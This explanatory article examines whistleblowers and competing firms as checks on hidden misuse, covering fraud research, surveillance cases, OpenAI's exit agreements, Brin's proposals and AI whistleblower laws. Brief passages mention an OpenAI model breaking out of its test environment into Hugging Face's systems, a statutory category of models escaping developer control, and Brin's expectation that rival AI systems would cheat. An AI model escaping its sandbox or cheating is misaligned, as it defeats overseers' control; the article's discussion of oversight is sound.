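# Whistleblowers and rival firms as checks on the misuse of advanced technology

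## How misuse stays hidden, and who can expose it

Whistleblowing is the reporting of wrongdoing or danger inside an organisation to someone able to act on it. Whistleblowers are usually employees or contractors. The European Union and the United States both protect them by law, and the United States also pays them in some fields, such as securities trading. Since 2024, employees, lawyers and legislators have pressed for similar arrangements at frontier AI companies, which develop the most capable general-purpose AI models. One proposal would also use rivalry between these companies as a check, on the reasoning that competitors have an interest in exposing each other. Most of the measured evidence on either check comes from older subjects (fraud, securities, pollution, public spending), so applying it to AI relies partly on analogy.

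### Corporate misuse and state misuse

Corporate misuse is a company's use of its products, technology or records to deceive people or expose them to harm. It includes fraud, hiding a known danger, and using personal data unlawfully. Bernard Madoff's investment firm in New York, for example, committed fraud for years by running a Ponzi scheme, which pays earlier investors with later investors' money. The scheme did not collapse until December 2008.

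State misuse is the use of public power outside the law, such as surveillance that no statute permits, unlawful force, or officials' use of citizens' records for purposes the law does not allow. The National Security Agency (NSA), the American electronic-intelligence service, for years collected phone records in bulk, though not the content of the calls. In September 2020 a federal appeals court found that this had violated the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, the 1978 law on such spying, according to *NSA Bulk Phone Data Collection Unlawful, Appeals Court Rules* in Lawfare, a publication on national-security law. The judges were less certain about whether the collection was also unconstitutional. Lawfare described it as "possibly" unconstitutional, while *Appeals Court* (2020), from EPIC, a privacy group that had filed a brief in the case, used the word "likely".

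Corporate and state misuse differ most in who can step in. The state can investigate, fine and prosecute a company that does wrong. When officials do wrong, the investigators, prosecutors and judges work for the same state. Officials can also classify the evidence, so an employee who shows it to an outsider may be committing a crime. The two kinds of misuse sometimes overlap, because governments often depend on private firms for the means. The NSA, for example, got its phone records from phone companies.

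### What insiders see

People outside a company see its products, while insiders see the test results, the incident logs and management's orders. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2019/1937* (2019), which protects whistleblowers across the Union, is based partly on this difference. According to its preamble, evidence about product safety comes primarily from the firms that make and distribute the product.

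The gap between what insiders and outsiders know may be wider for AI. In *Protecting AI Whistleblowers*, Bullock and Arnold (2025) describe an imaginary company whose routine internal test shows that users can talk its new model into planning and executing devastating cyberattacks. Under pressure to match its competitors, the company adds safeguards that its own staff think are easy to get round, releases the model, and misstates the test results in public. Customers would notice only a good new model. So would most officials, because the United States then required few safety tests or outside audits of AI. Bullock and Arnold add that the people who built a model are often the only ones who know enough to spot its risks.

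Nobody can count the frauds that stay hidden, so it is hard to measure how much outsiders miss. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2023), in *How pervasive is corporate fraud?*, got around this problem by studying the collapse of Arthur Andersen, the auditor of the energy company Enron. Andersen audited roughly a fifth of large listed American companies. When the Enron scandal destroyed it, those companies had to find new auditors. The new auditors, journalists and short-sellers (investors who profit when a share price falls) all examined them with unusual suspicion.

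Let F be the share of companies committing fraud, d the chance that a fraud comes to light in normal times, and s the chance that it comes to light under the extra scrutiny. The share of companies with an exposed fraud is F × d among other auditors' clients and F × s among Andersen's former clients. Dividing the first by the second cancels F and leaves d/s, which came to about 0.33, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 0.45. Since s cannot exceed 1, d cannot exceed d/s, so at most about a third of frauds come to light in normal times.

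That figure is the average of two measures, corrected accounts and frauds that auditors exposed. The other measures gave values up to 0.52. The figure also assumes that Andersen's clients were no more likely to commit fraud than other companies, which earlier accounting research supports, and it counts alleged frauds, because companies settle these cases before a verdict. Even with these limits, it comes from a field where every large company has an outside auditor. An internal safety test may be read by no one outside the company, so concealment there probably comes to light no more often.

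Employees are among the main groups that expose corporate fraud. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2007) credited employees with exposing 19% of cases at large American companies, industry regulators with 16%, the media and auditors with 14% each, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator of financial markets, with 6%. In the journal version, published in 2010, they attributed the pattern to differences in each group's access to information and in the money and reputation it stood to gain.

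*Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026), from the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), gives a similar share for a much larger collection of 2,402 cases. Tips uncovered 43% of the cases, and employees supplied 55% of the tips, so employee tips uncovered roughly a quarter of all cases. Competitors supplied 2% of the tips, which uncovered less than 1% of all cases. But these are frauds against employers, who want to hear about them, and competitors have no particular reason to help. The 2% is therefore a poor guide to the rival report, which is information about a firm's own wrongdoing that a competitor gives to an authority or a court.

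### The five steps of exposure

Hidden misuse is remedied only if someone knows about it and reports it, and a body with power over the wrongdoer receives the report and acts on it. If the wrongdoer contests the action, a court also has to uphold it. Suppose, for illustration, that each of these five steps has an independent 80% chance of success. The whole sequence then succeeds about 33% of the time, and making any one step certain raises that only to 41%. In practice the steps are not independent, because people who expect nobody to act are less likely to speak.

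Secrecy can keep even an organisation's own leaders from learning about misuse. In January 2026 the US Justice Department told a court that staff of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a team the Trump administration had placed inside federal agencies, had shared Social Security data through an outside server that the Social Security Administration had not approved. According to FedScoop's *DOGE likely violated order on Social Security data, court filing shows*, the agency's senior officials had not known, and they still could not tell what the team had shared or whether the data remained on that server.

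Charles Borges, then chief data officer of the Social Security Administration, warned in a 2025 complaint that DOGE had copied the records of more than 300 million people to a vulnerable cloud server. The agency denied it, and he soon left. *DOGE shared Social Security data to unauthorized server, according to court filing* (Luhby and Sneed, 2026) describes his departure as a forced resignation. The later filing supported his general claim that data had been mishandled but did not settle his specific claim about the copied database. In November 2026 the watchdog group American Oversight was suing the agency for records, according to *Watchdog sues to learn if DOGE employee stole database* (NJTODAY.NEWS, 2026).

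Organisations can retaliate against whistleblowers through dismissal, demotion, threats or the loss of shares, and fear of this discourages people who know about misuse from reporting it. In a 2023 survey of more than 2,800 American employees by the Ethics & Compliance Initiative, 64% of those who had seen misconduct reported it, down from 75% in 2017, and the rate of perceived retaliation was 49% (ECI, 2025). The survey covered all kinds of misconduct, much of it presumably minor.

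The best recent evidence on more serious matters comes from a small study. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) examines 30 cases drawn at random from lists of notable whistleblowers. At least 90% were insiders, and organisations retaliated against 57% to 67% of them (the range reflects cases with missing information). At least 43% had feared retaliation, and at least 40% had doubted that anyone would act. The sample includes only people who spoke up and became well known, so it probably understates how strongly fear deters whistleblowers.

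Contracts can silence employees, as threats can. In 2024 news broke that OpenAI had pressed departing employees to sign broad agreements to stay silent or lose their vested shares in the company. OpenAI apologised and said it would not enforce the terms.

The law addresses potential whistleblowers' fear in two main ways. It can forbid retaliation against anyone who makes a protected disclosure, meaning a report whose subject, recipient and form meet the law's conditions. As American law stood in mid-2025, an employee of an AI company who reported a danger that broke no law could hardly count on this protection. The law can also offer the whistleblower a reward, usually a percentage of the sanction, which is the money the wrongdoer has to pay. The SEC's programme pays between 10% and 30%. The law can go further by allowing a qui tam suit, in which a private person, the relator, sues on the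 government's behalf for a share of the money recovered, and so does not have to wait for an official to take up the case.

A report also needs to reach an authority that can handle it. No authority may be responsible for the matter, as when a dangerous AI model breaks no rule, or the responsible authority may have too few staff to read the reports it receives. Beri and Baker cite a count of 30 to 50 staff for the SEC's whistleblower programme, while the Commission received about 24,980 tips and complaints in the 2024 financial year, roughly 500 or more per staff member.

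The Madoff case shows that a regulator can receive good reports of fraud and still fail to act on them properly. Between June 1992 and December 2008, the SEC received six substantive complaints about him. One informant, quoted in the SEC Office of Inspector General's *Report of Investigation*, suspected "a highly sophisticated scheme on a massive scale" and had withdrawn more than $5 million. The SEC carried out three examinations and two investigations, but the inspector general judged none of them thorough or competent. Some of the staff were juniors who did not understand options trading or Ponzi schemes, according to Time's *SEC Internal Review Cites Multiple Failures on Madoff*. If the SEC had properly investigated the first complaint, it could have uncovered the fraud sixteen years earlier.

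In such a case, people naturally suspect capture, meaning that a regulator or court regularly serves the interests of those it should restrain. The inspector general found no evidence that improper connections to Madoff had influenced the staff who examined his firm. Incompetence and indifference were enough to explain the failure. But a captured agency would have looked much the same to the people who sent the complaints, and theories of capture have to account for that.

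Secrecy also makes misuse hard to challenge in court, where a plaintiff must show facts that the defendant holds. In February 2013, in *Clapper v. Amnesty International USA*, the U.S. Supreme Court ruled against lawyers, journalists and human-rights groups who had challenged a law on surveillance of foreigners abroad. They argued that the government was reasonably likely to intercept their conversations with foreign contacts in the future, and that they were already spending money and effort to guard against this. The justices held by five votes to four that they had no standing, the legal right to bring the case, partly because they had "no actual knowledge" of whom the government targeted. The majority denied that this put the law beyond judicial review, noting for example that a special surveillance court had to approve the government's procedures. But that court sits in secret, and the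 people under surveillance do not normally appear before it.

Less than four months later Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, revealed the separate phone-records programme. Basaaly Moalin had been convicted earlier that year of sending money to the Somali group al-Shabaab. Lawfare's *Metadata Collection Violated FISA, Ninth Circuit Rules* recounts that before his trial he had asked for the documents behind the surveillance used against him, and the judge had refused. With the programme public, his appeal led to the Ninth Circuit's 2020 ruling that the metadata collection had violated FISA. The ruling came five years after Congress had passed a law to end the programme, and it left his conviction and those of his three co-defendants in place.

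### Whom a whistleblower can tell

A whistleblower can go to the organisation itself, to a public authority or to the press. The European Union's whistleblower directive calls these internal reporting, external reporting and public disclosure. It requires companies with 50 or more workers to set up internal channels, and encourages workers to use them first if the company can deal with the problem and the worker sees no risk of retaliation. Workers may also go straight to an authority, which must normally acknowledge the report within seven days and give feedback within three months, or six in justified cases. National rules on classified information still apply, so the directive helps least in exposing state misuse that is hidden by classification.

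Reporting wrongdoing inside the organisation is the quickest way to get it fixed, and it keeps trade secrets private. But an internal report is useless or harmful if the person who receives it also ordered the wrongdoing. An authority can demand documents and impose sanctions, if it does its job. The press can do neither, but it can draw the attention of people who can, though the whistleblower then loses control over who reads the material.

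Half of the 30 whistleblowers Beri and Baker studied first reported inside their organisation. By their last report, at least 83% had gone outside it, to authorities, journalists or others, which fits the idea that people turn outward when nobody inside responds. Four of the 30 sought anonymity, and all four had it for a time. Chelsea Manning, who leaked to WikiLeaks, and Reality Winner, who leaked to the news site The Intercept, later lost it.

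## Why rivalry and protected insiders are proposed together

Whistleblowing channels work only if someone uses them, and the people who know about misuse usually have more to lose than to gain by reporting it. Vandekerckhove (2026) notes that 15% of employees in a recent Transparency International study believed that wrongdoing was taking place at their workplace. An employee who reports it bears most of the loss alone, in pay, shares and goodwill, while most of the benefit goes to customers, investors or the public. A competing firm, by contrast, stands to win customers and staff if a rival's misconduct comes out, but it sees little more of that rival than any customer does.

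The case for combining the two checks is that the employee has the documents, while the competitor has money, lawyers and a motive. If the company dismisses the employee, a competitor in the same trade can offer a similar job. It can also corroborate the report, because AI companies run much the same tests and its engineers could tell an official whether a leaked result is alarming or routine. And a competitor can keep pressing an authority that would rather let the matter drop, which is hard for one unemployed person to do.

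Whistleblowers also help rival firms. When a firm accuses a competitor, the competitor can reply that the accuser wants its customers. Internal documents from one of the competitor's employees rebut that reply better than anything the accuser could say.

### When reporting is worth the risk

A simple rule makes it easier to see where a competitor could change an employee's mind. The employee reports if

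p × s × F + m > r × L

Here p is the chance that the report leads to a sanction, F is the size of the sanction, and s is the share of it that the law pays as a reward, so their product is the average reward the employee can expect. The term m is the value in money that the employee places on reporting for other reasons, such as conscience, anger or the hope of preventing harm. On the other side, r is the chance of retaliation and L is the loss it would bring. L can be very large at AI companies. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the researchers whom OpenAI pressed to sign its exit agreement, put nearly $2 million at risk by refusing, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026).

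In a hypothetical case, an engineer at an AI company knows that managers falsified a safety test that the law required them to report. The sanction would be $20 million, and the engineer's reward would be 15% of it, or $3 million. The engineer values reporting for its own sake at $50,000. The chance of retaliation is 60%, close to the rate Beri and Baker found among well-known whistleblowers, and retaliation would cost the engineer $1.5 million in pay and shares. On its own, the report has a 10% chance of leading to a sanction. A rival's corroboration would raise this to 25%, and a job offer from the rival would cut the loss from retaliation to $800,000.

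| Invented case | p | L | p × s × F + m | r × L | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rival | 10% | $1,500,000 | $350,000 | $900,000 | Silence |
| Rival corroborates | 25% | $1,500,000 | $800,000 | $900,000 | Silence |
| Rival offers a job | 10% | $800,000 | $350,000 | $480,000 | Silence |
| Rival does both | 25% | $800,000 | $800,000 | $480,000 | Report |

These numbers are chosen so that neither kind of help is enough on its own. With a smaller loss at stake, either would be enough, and with a much smaller sanction, both together would fail. But whatever the numbers, because p multiplies s, corroboration adds nothing to the expected reward if the law pays none. The engineer would then be weighing $50,000 against $480,000, even with a job waiting. (In practice m probably rises with p too, since people care whether their report leads to anything.) This is a reason to pair rivals with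 paid whistleblowers and not only with protected ones.

The rule also gives some idea of how much a rival helps. Without one, the reward would have to exceed 42.5% of the sanction before the engineer spoke, well above the SEC programme's 30% maximum. With one, about 9% would be enough. But legal protection alone could achieve the same result if it cut the chance of retaliation from 60% to below about 23%. Employees protected that well would need a rival much less, though an authority may still want the rival's evidence.

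Real people are probably more reluctant than the rule implies. It treats a likely loss of $1 million and an equally likely gain of $1 million as cancelling out, but few people with a mortgage would take that gamble. Dismissal also usually comes long before any reward, so a new job is especially valuable. The Patriot Post (2025) reports that an official who handles misconduct allegations at Northwestern University has found whistleblowers places in other laboratories before telling the accused about an inquiry. One graduate student there waited a year to report, until just after receiving a doctorate.

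The rule also adds money (s) to conscience (m) as if the two were independent. If payment made people feel like informers for hire, raising s would lower m and might not increase reporting. Butler, Serra and Spagnolo (2017), in *Motivating Whistleblowers*, tested this in a laboratory. Rewards made participants significantly more likely to report, and did not substantially crowd out the motives that come from expecting others' approval or disapproval.

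### Brin's reciprocal accountability

David Brin, an American scientist and science-fiction novelist, has argued for both checks for decades and comes closest to fitting them into one theory. Under what he calls reciprocal accountability, people and institutions watch each other as equals and speak up about what they take to be lies or mistakes. In *Science as the ultimate accountability process* and neighbouring posts, Brin (2025) argues that everyone is deluded about something, but people seldom share exactly the same delusions, so they can often see each other's errors when they are blind to their own. On his account, societies with free speech and rival centres of power therefore caught more of their errors than rulers who silenced their critics.

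*Disputation Arenas*, Brin's 2000 law-journal article, describes the institutions he has in mind: science, democracy, the courts and markets. He later added sport. In each, selfish people compete under rules that generations have adjusted "to reduce cheating and let quality or truth win much of the time". Competitors first prepare in private, as lawyers do with clients and scientists in laboratories, then meet their opponents in the open, in a courtroom, an election or a conference. Brin wants to keep the private phase because people need somewhere safe to plan. On this account, a concealed safety test is preparation that never reaches the open phase unless a whistleblower discloses it.

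Brin argues that such competition needs regulation because cheaters always ruin it otherwise. Brin (2026), in *Contemplating Artificial Intelligence*, also calls regulated competitive systems "inherently unstable" and says that oligarchs constantly threaten democracy and markets. Some body has to write the rules, so his theory depends on a regulator that the strongest competitors would like to control.

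Brin's support for paying whistleblowers predates most of the current debate. In a blog post, Brin (2013) recalled that he had been pushing for twenty years for a "Henchman's Prize", which would give a million dollars and a new identity to whoever exposed the worst concealed plot with full evidence. As he describes it, the payment would depend on the evidence rather than on a regulator winning a case, and the new identity would make retaliation much harder.

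In May 2025 Brin also endorsed an essay by Chris Said that calls for cash rewards for people who expose scientific fraud. Brin thought Said had exaggerated the amount of fraud but liked the remedy, because it would add a financial incentive to the rivalry that already drives scientists. Said's evidence gives less support to rivalry. *Bounty Hunters for Science* (Said, 2025) describes an influential Alzheimer's researcher whose work led to a drug that was tested on 2,000 patients. Said reports doctored images and other misconduct in 20 of the researcher's papers. The scientist who uncovered this was working for short-sellers who had bet against the drug company.

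Said concludes that ordinary science exposes too little fraud, because exposing it is awkward and few people want to do it. He would reward insiders in particular, since a graduate student who accuses a supervisor may lose a doctorate and every future reference. Brin puts science at the forefront of reciprocal accountability, yet here the exposure came from people with a financial stake in it. This suggests that professional rivalry alone will not be enough, and it is a good argument for adding rewards to competition.

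### Rival AI systems

Brin proposes making AI systems rivals of one another. He reasons that people cannot follow an advanced system's decisions fast enough to catch its errors, so other systems of similar ability must do it. *Give Every AI a Soul—or Else*, his 2023 essay in Wired, proposes to get them competing, "even tattling or whistle-blowing on each other". To compete this way, each system would need a registered identity and a physical home for its core. *Claude answers GPT re ailien minds* (Brin, 2026) includes a summary of his latest book that the AI model Claude wrote and Brin presents as accurate. According to the summary, a system without a lasting identity cannot earn a reputation, and without reputations nobody can hold systems to account as a market does.

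Brin (2023) suggests in *Can dumb apes plan for future AI demigods?* that AI systems could earn memory, processing power or access to resources in the physical world by exposing a rival's faults. Systems that grew and also behaved well could reproduce by dividing into smaller ones, which would keep the contest fair. A reader of his blog objected that the proposal invites an arms race and that competitive games need rules and referees. Brin agreed. He expects some systems to cheat, but trusts that others will see the benefits of fair competition and improve on his design.

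This differs from a scheme in which companies expose each other and human employees report misuse. Brin says that rivalry between AIs is impossible while a corporation controls them, and corporations control today's frontier models. His evidence is also a very broad comparison of two centuries of relatively open societies with several thousand years of kings and priests, from which he concludes that competitive accountability is the only thing that has ever worked. But those two centuries also brought mass schooling, cheap energy and professional civil services, and the comparison cannot separate their effects from those of competition. It makes competition a plausible check but offers little evidence about how one firm would come to expose another.

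### The objection from unequal power

Brin's 1998 book *The Transparent Society* argued that people can live with surveillance if they can watch the watchers in return. His best-known critic, the security technologist Bruce Schneier, replied in *The Myth of the "Transparent Society"* (2008) that this exchange is fair only between parties of similar power. A police officer who sees a citizen's identification can search databases and create a record, while the citizen can do almost nothing with the officer's. Schneier compares existing power to an exponent, because the more power a party has, the more it gains from each new piece of information. Dan Geer, another security specialist, later made the same point. In *deep insights on info age problems*, Brin (2013) complained that Geer had dismissed mutual transparency too quickly.

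*In Defense of a Transparent Society* gives Brin's fuller answer, which is that citizens cannot match the powerful individually but can divide them and set them against each other, such as unions against management, trial lawyers against corporations, and regulators against moguls. Citizens can also pool their influence in campaigning organisations. Brin concedes that "elites keep rediscovering tricks of secret collusion".

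Schneier's objection applies strongly to a lone whistleblower facing an employer. It applies less to two large companies watching each other, or to an employee backed by a large company, so combining rivalry with protected insiders partly answers it. One of Schneier's own cases supports this. Erik Crespo, aged 17, secretly recorded an interrogation that a New York detective later denied under oath. After the defence produced the recording, prosecutors offered Crespo seven years instead of 15, and the detective faced perjury charges. The recording helped because prosecutors and a court had power over the detective.

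Schneier has also criticised paid reporting. *AI and the SEC Whistleblower Program* likens the SEC's programme to tax farming, the Roman practice of licensing private contractors to collect taxes. The contractors abused taxpayers to raise short-term revenue. A rival with customers to win is similarly tempted to over-report, so whoever receives the reports must be able to reject bad ones.

### A laboratory test of competition

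Competition might also make employees less willing to report, if it makes them more loyal to their firm or persuades them that everyone cheats. Economists had mostly studied whistleblowing in one firm at a time. Konstantinos Ioannidis, an economist at the University of Cambridge, designed an experiment to compare independent firms with competing ones and registered it in March 2023 as *Whistleblowing and Competition*. He predicted that competition would reduce reporting and increase lawbreaking.

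Each session had 15 participants, who played 12 rounds. Three managed a firm throughout, and the other 12 took turns as employees, two to a firm, and as members of the public. The employees did sums, which earned money for themselves and the firm. The manager could then double the firm's surplus by solving at least three of six multiplication problems or by breaking the law. Breaking the law always worked, but it took 20 units of money from each of the six members of the public. Employees decided whether they would report a lawbreaking manager before they knew whether theirs had broken the law. If the manager had, the experimenters carried out the decision of one employee, chosen at random. A report cost the employee 25 units and the manager 70.

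The three firms were independent in half the sessions and competed in the other half. When they competed, the firm with the largest surplus gained another 50%, and the other two lost 25%. Competition made lawbreaking more tempting. With the usual surplus of 120 units, a manager with no chance of solving the multiplication problems gained 60 units by breaking the law when the firms were independent, and between 75 and 120 when they competed, depending on how many of the other firms doubled their surplus.

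*Whistleblowing and competition* (Ioannidis, 2025) reports that employees chose to report in 30.7% of their decisions at independent firms and 25.7% at competing firms, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.11). Managers broke the law 8.3% of the time in independent firms and 22.6% in competing ones. This difference is large but statistically borderline (p = 0.051), because each group had only 24 managers.

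Ioannidis had calculated that the experiment could reliably detect a fall in reporting of about 10 percentage points, so it could well have missed a true fall of five. In *The sound of silence*, a newer version of the paper, he describes the overall effect on reporting as null. Reporting did fall significantly among participants recruited in Birmingham, but not among those in Cambridge, and he has no firm explanation for the difference.

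Taken at face value, these figures mean that unreported lawbreaking rose from about 6% of managers' decisions to about 17%, almost entirely because managers broke the law more often. But firms in this experiment could not report each other, hire each other's employees or confirm a report, and employees received no reward. Ioannidis was testing competition without any of the features that are supposed to make it useful to whistleblowers. His results suggest that adding competitors alone does not produce more reports and may well produce more misconduct, a danger also raised in arguments about AI races.

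*On Cheating and Whistle-Blowing* models a contest in which two people compete for a prize, either honestly or by cheating, and an inspector asks the loser whether the winner cheated. In the model's only equilibrium, the inspector tests the winner if and only if the loser accuses the winner of cheating. Contestants cheat less than they would if the loser were not asked, and the inspector needs fewer tests. Only losers who cheated themselves make accusations, presumably because someone who cheated and still lost has good reason to suspect the winner.

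### Where the pair breaks down

Real firms that engage in the same misconduct as a rival may be less bold than that loser, since an investigation of one firm can spread to the whole industry. Authorities partly address this problem in price-fixing cartels, where every member is guilty, by offering amnesty or money to a member that reports the others. Ioannidis cites several laboratory experiments in which such offers helped to uncover cartels. One of them found that the offers worked better against cartels of seven firms than of two, so they may work less well in an industry with few leading companies.

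Shared misconduct may also make employees less likely to report. In Ioannidis's data, employees who expected lawbreaking to be 10 percentage points more common were about three percentage points less likely to report. His explanation is that they expected to face the negative consequences of reporting on more occasions. That would not apply to an employee who has already seen the misconduct, but the feeling that everyone does it might still deter them.

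The job offer is also less dependable than the invented example suggests. If competitors agree not to hire each other's staff, the engineer's loss goes back to $1.5 million, and silence is again the better choice even with corroboration. Even without such an agreement, a company with secrets of its own may not want to hire someone who has just reported an employer. A sincere offer can also damage the engineer's credibility, because the accused firm's lawyers will call it payment for testimony or a way of buying trade secrets. In the example, the engineer would be better off keeping quiet if this lowered the chance of a sanction below about 14%.

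Finally, a competitor can only help with a report it knows about. The law doesn't normally protect disclosures to competitors, so an employee who gives one internal documents is more likely to be sued over trade secrets. The competitor therefore has to wait until the matter becomes public or an official asks for its opinion. That may be enough if the AI model has been released, because the competitor's engineers can test it themselves and try to reproduce the danger once they know where to look. They can't do this with a model that the company uses only internally.

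## Legal protection for employees who report

A rival firm can seldom help until a report is public, so an employee deciding whether to report needs to know what the law would do if the company retaliated. The research institute LawAI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* explains that US federal statutes protect private employees only in particular industries or on particular subjects. For example, one law covers railway workers who report safety hazards, and another covers workers in food factories. Most other private employees depend on state law. Judges in many states forbid dismissals that violate "public policy", but an employee can rarely tell in advance whether a court will apply that rule to a particular report.

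### The OpenAI exit agreements

No whistleblower law specifically covered employees of AI companies in May 2024, when news broke of the exit agreements that OpenAI had pushed departing staff to sign. The agreements would have barred them for life from criticising the company, even if they relied only on public facts. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of those employees, refused to sign though he stood to lose nearly $2 million. OpenAI backed down after the press coverage, with little pressure from the law. The best legal argument the employees' lawyers found was for a complaint to the SEC, whose rules forbid agreements that stop people from reporting securities violations to it. Those rules protect investors, and would not have helped someone worried about a dangerous model.

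In June 2024 Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They complained that confidentiality agreements "block us from voicing our concerns". Ordinary whistleblower laws did not help either, because they protect people who report illegal acts, and many of the risks that worried the signatories were not yet illegal.

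The letter asked companies to promise not to enforce agreements that forbid criticism about risk, and to give employees an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert body. It also asked them to allow open criticism, and not to retaliate against employees who publish confidential information about risks after other routes have failed. Legislators have since taken up parts of the first two commitments, but no American law or bill on AI has adopted the last.

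### The laws and bills

The table compares the texts that matter most to someone working at a frontier AI company, as they stood in early December 2026.

| Law or bill | Status | Whom it protects | Dangers it covers when no law is broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| California Labor Code, section 1102.5 | In force | All employees in the state | None |
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Frontier developers' employees who handle the risk of critical safety incidents | Catastrophic risk: more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage |
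| New York Labor Law, section 740 | In force | Current and former employees, and some contractors | A substantial and specific danger to public health or safety |
| Federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Pending in the Senate | Current and former employees and contractors | A company's failure to respond properly to a substantial and specific danger |
| EU whistleblower directive, applied to the AI Act | In force for the AI Act since August 2026 | Workers, contractors, shareholders, job applicants and others | None, but the AI Act makes it a breach to ignore some dangers |

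New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025. From January 2027, it will require large AI developers to publish safety plans and report incidents. An early draft forbade retaliation, but the final text does not, so employees in New York depend on the state's general labour law, which is one of the broadest in the country.

Chuck Grassley, the Iowa Republican who chairs the Senate Judiciary Committee, sponsored the federal bill with two other Republicans and three Democrats. In June 2026 he and Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat, introduced nearly identical protections as an amendment to the defence bill that Congress passes every year. A House draft bill, the Great American AI Act, also includes whistleblower protections.

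### Who is covered

SB 53 protects the smallest group, covering only employees whose jobs include assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team who comes across an alarming test result in a company chat is not protected. Contractors are also excluded, although an earlier version of the bill included them. So if a company moved its most sensitive tests to an outside firm, SB 53 would protect fewer of the people who saw the results.

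The federal bill, the U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, reaches much further. It defines an employer as almost anyone in commerce who pays a person for work, so it would cover a hospital or bank that used AI unlawfully as well as a company that develops AI. It also protects former employees, whom an old employer can still hurt by blacklisting them or withholding shares. Grassley's bill covered contractors from the start, although Sayidali and colleagues credit the defence-bill version with adding them.

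Besides workers, the EU directive protects shareholders, job applicants, and colleagues or relatives who might suffer because of a report. Laws of this kind do little for complete outsiders, who have no job at the company to lose. Harry Markopolos, who warned the SEC about Madoff, is one of only two people in Beri and Baker's sample of 30 who were certainly outsiders.

### Breaches of law and lawful dangers

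The biggest difference between these laws is whether a whistleblower has to point to a breach of law. California's general statute, section 1102.5, is strong in other ways, but it protects only reports of a violation of a federal, state or local rule. Bullock and Arnold argue that this requirement suits AI badly because law lags behind technology. They compare AI to music-sharing. When Napster started in 1999, nobody could be sure it was illegal. By the time the courts had settled that, similar services with slightly different technology had appeared, and lower courts held some of them lawful until the Supreme Court intervened in 2005.

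Bullock and Arnold's imaginary company released a model after its own tests had shown that the model could carry out devastating cyberattacks. Suppose one of its safety testers reports the results to an official. Section 1102.5 protects the tester only if the release, or the false public statements about it, broke some law. A prosecutor might find such a law after a disaster, but the tester needs to know beforehand. SB 53 adds little unless the expected harm is very large. Bullock and Arnold put the damage in their example at tens of millions of dollars, far below the $1 billion threshold. SB 53 also protects reports that a company has broken SB 53 itself, for example by misleading the public about catastrophic risks, but the same threshold defines which risks count as catastrophic.

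LawAI gives a harder example. A company finds that its model gives excellent instructions for making ordinary explosives and using them in terrorist attacks, then publicly misstates the test results. LawAI was writing about the bill, which at that stage set the threshold at 100 people, but the enacted version would probably also leave an employee who reported this unprotected. The law counts only certain kinds of catastrophe, such as those that involve biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons, attacks or serious crimes that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight, or a model that escapes its developer's control. It does not count bombings by people who followed a model's advice, however many people they kill.

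The federal bill would protect both testers if their companies had failed to respond appropriately to a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. It would also protect reports of security lapses that might let someone steal a state-of-the-art model. Sayidali and colleagues test the standard on a real event, in which an OpenAI model undergoing a cybersecurity evaluation broke out of its test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. It is unclear whether any current law would have protected an employee who had foreseen this and warned a government body.

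The phrase "substantial and specific danger" comes from the law that protects federal employees, so courts have already interpreted it. Teresa Chambers, the chief of the United States Park Police, lost her job after she told the Washington Post in 2003 that too few officers were patrolling the parks and parkways around the capital. In 2010 a federal appeals court held that judges should consider how likely, imminent and serious the harm is. The board that hears such cases then ordered the government to reinstate her. She did not have to show that anyone had died, and the dangers she described were ordinary ones such as traffic accidents.

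For AI, that test favours warnings about a particular misuse of a particular model. An employee who believed that the whole industry was heading for disaster within a decade could say something about how serious the harm would be, but little that a court would accept about its likelihood or timing. Bullock and Arnold expect that the bill would leave such speculative fears unprotected. Some signatories of the "Right to Warn" letter were worried about that sort of risk. But a court would find it hard to tell a sincere forecast of this kind from an opinion about company strategy, and a company could hardly be expected to keep every employee who disagreed with its plans.

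The EU's whistleblower directive protects reports of breaches, including likely future ones, but not reports of lawful dangers. However, the AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks. A developer in Europe that ignored the cyberattack results would probably be in breach, and the tester could report it. Protection for reporting lawful dangers therefore matters most where there are few safety rules, as in the United States. If Congress passed strict rules on frontier models, a law that covered only breaches would protect far more people than it would now.

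### Who may receive a report

Employees can lose legal protection by reporting to the wrong person. Paul Somers, a vice-president at the property company Digital Realty, was dismissed after he complained to senior managers about possible securities violations. In 2018 the Supreme Court held unanimously that the Dodd-Frank Act, the 2010 law that created the SEC's reward programme, did not protect him because he had not reported to the SEC. Half of the whistleblowers in Beri and Baker's study first reported inside their organisations, as Somers did.

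The federal AI bill protects reports to regulators, law-enforcement agencies, the attorney general, any member of Congress, a supervisor, or a colleague whom the employee reasonably believes has authority to investigate. SB 53 similarly protects reports to California's attorney general, federal authorities, and people inside the company with suitable authority. It also requires the largest developers to run an anonymous internal channel, update the whistleblower monthly, and pass reports to directors at least quarterly. New York's labour law, by contrast, normally requires an employee to make a good-faith effort to tell the employer before going to a public body, with exceptions such as imminent danger.

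None of the American AI laws or bills protects an employee who goes to the press or to a campaigning group. The EU directive does in some circumstances, such as when an authority has failed to act in time or when the public faces an imminent danger. Kokotajlo most wanted to warn the public, and the federal bill would not have protected him for doing so.

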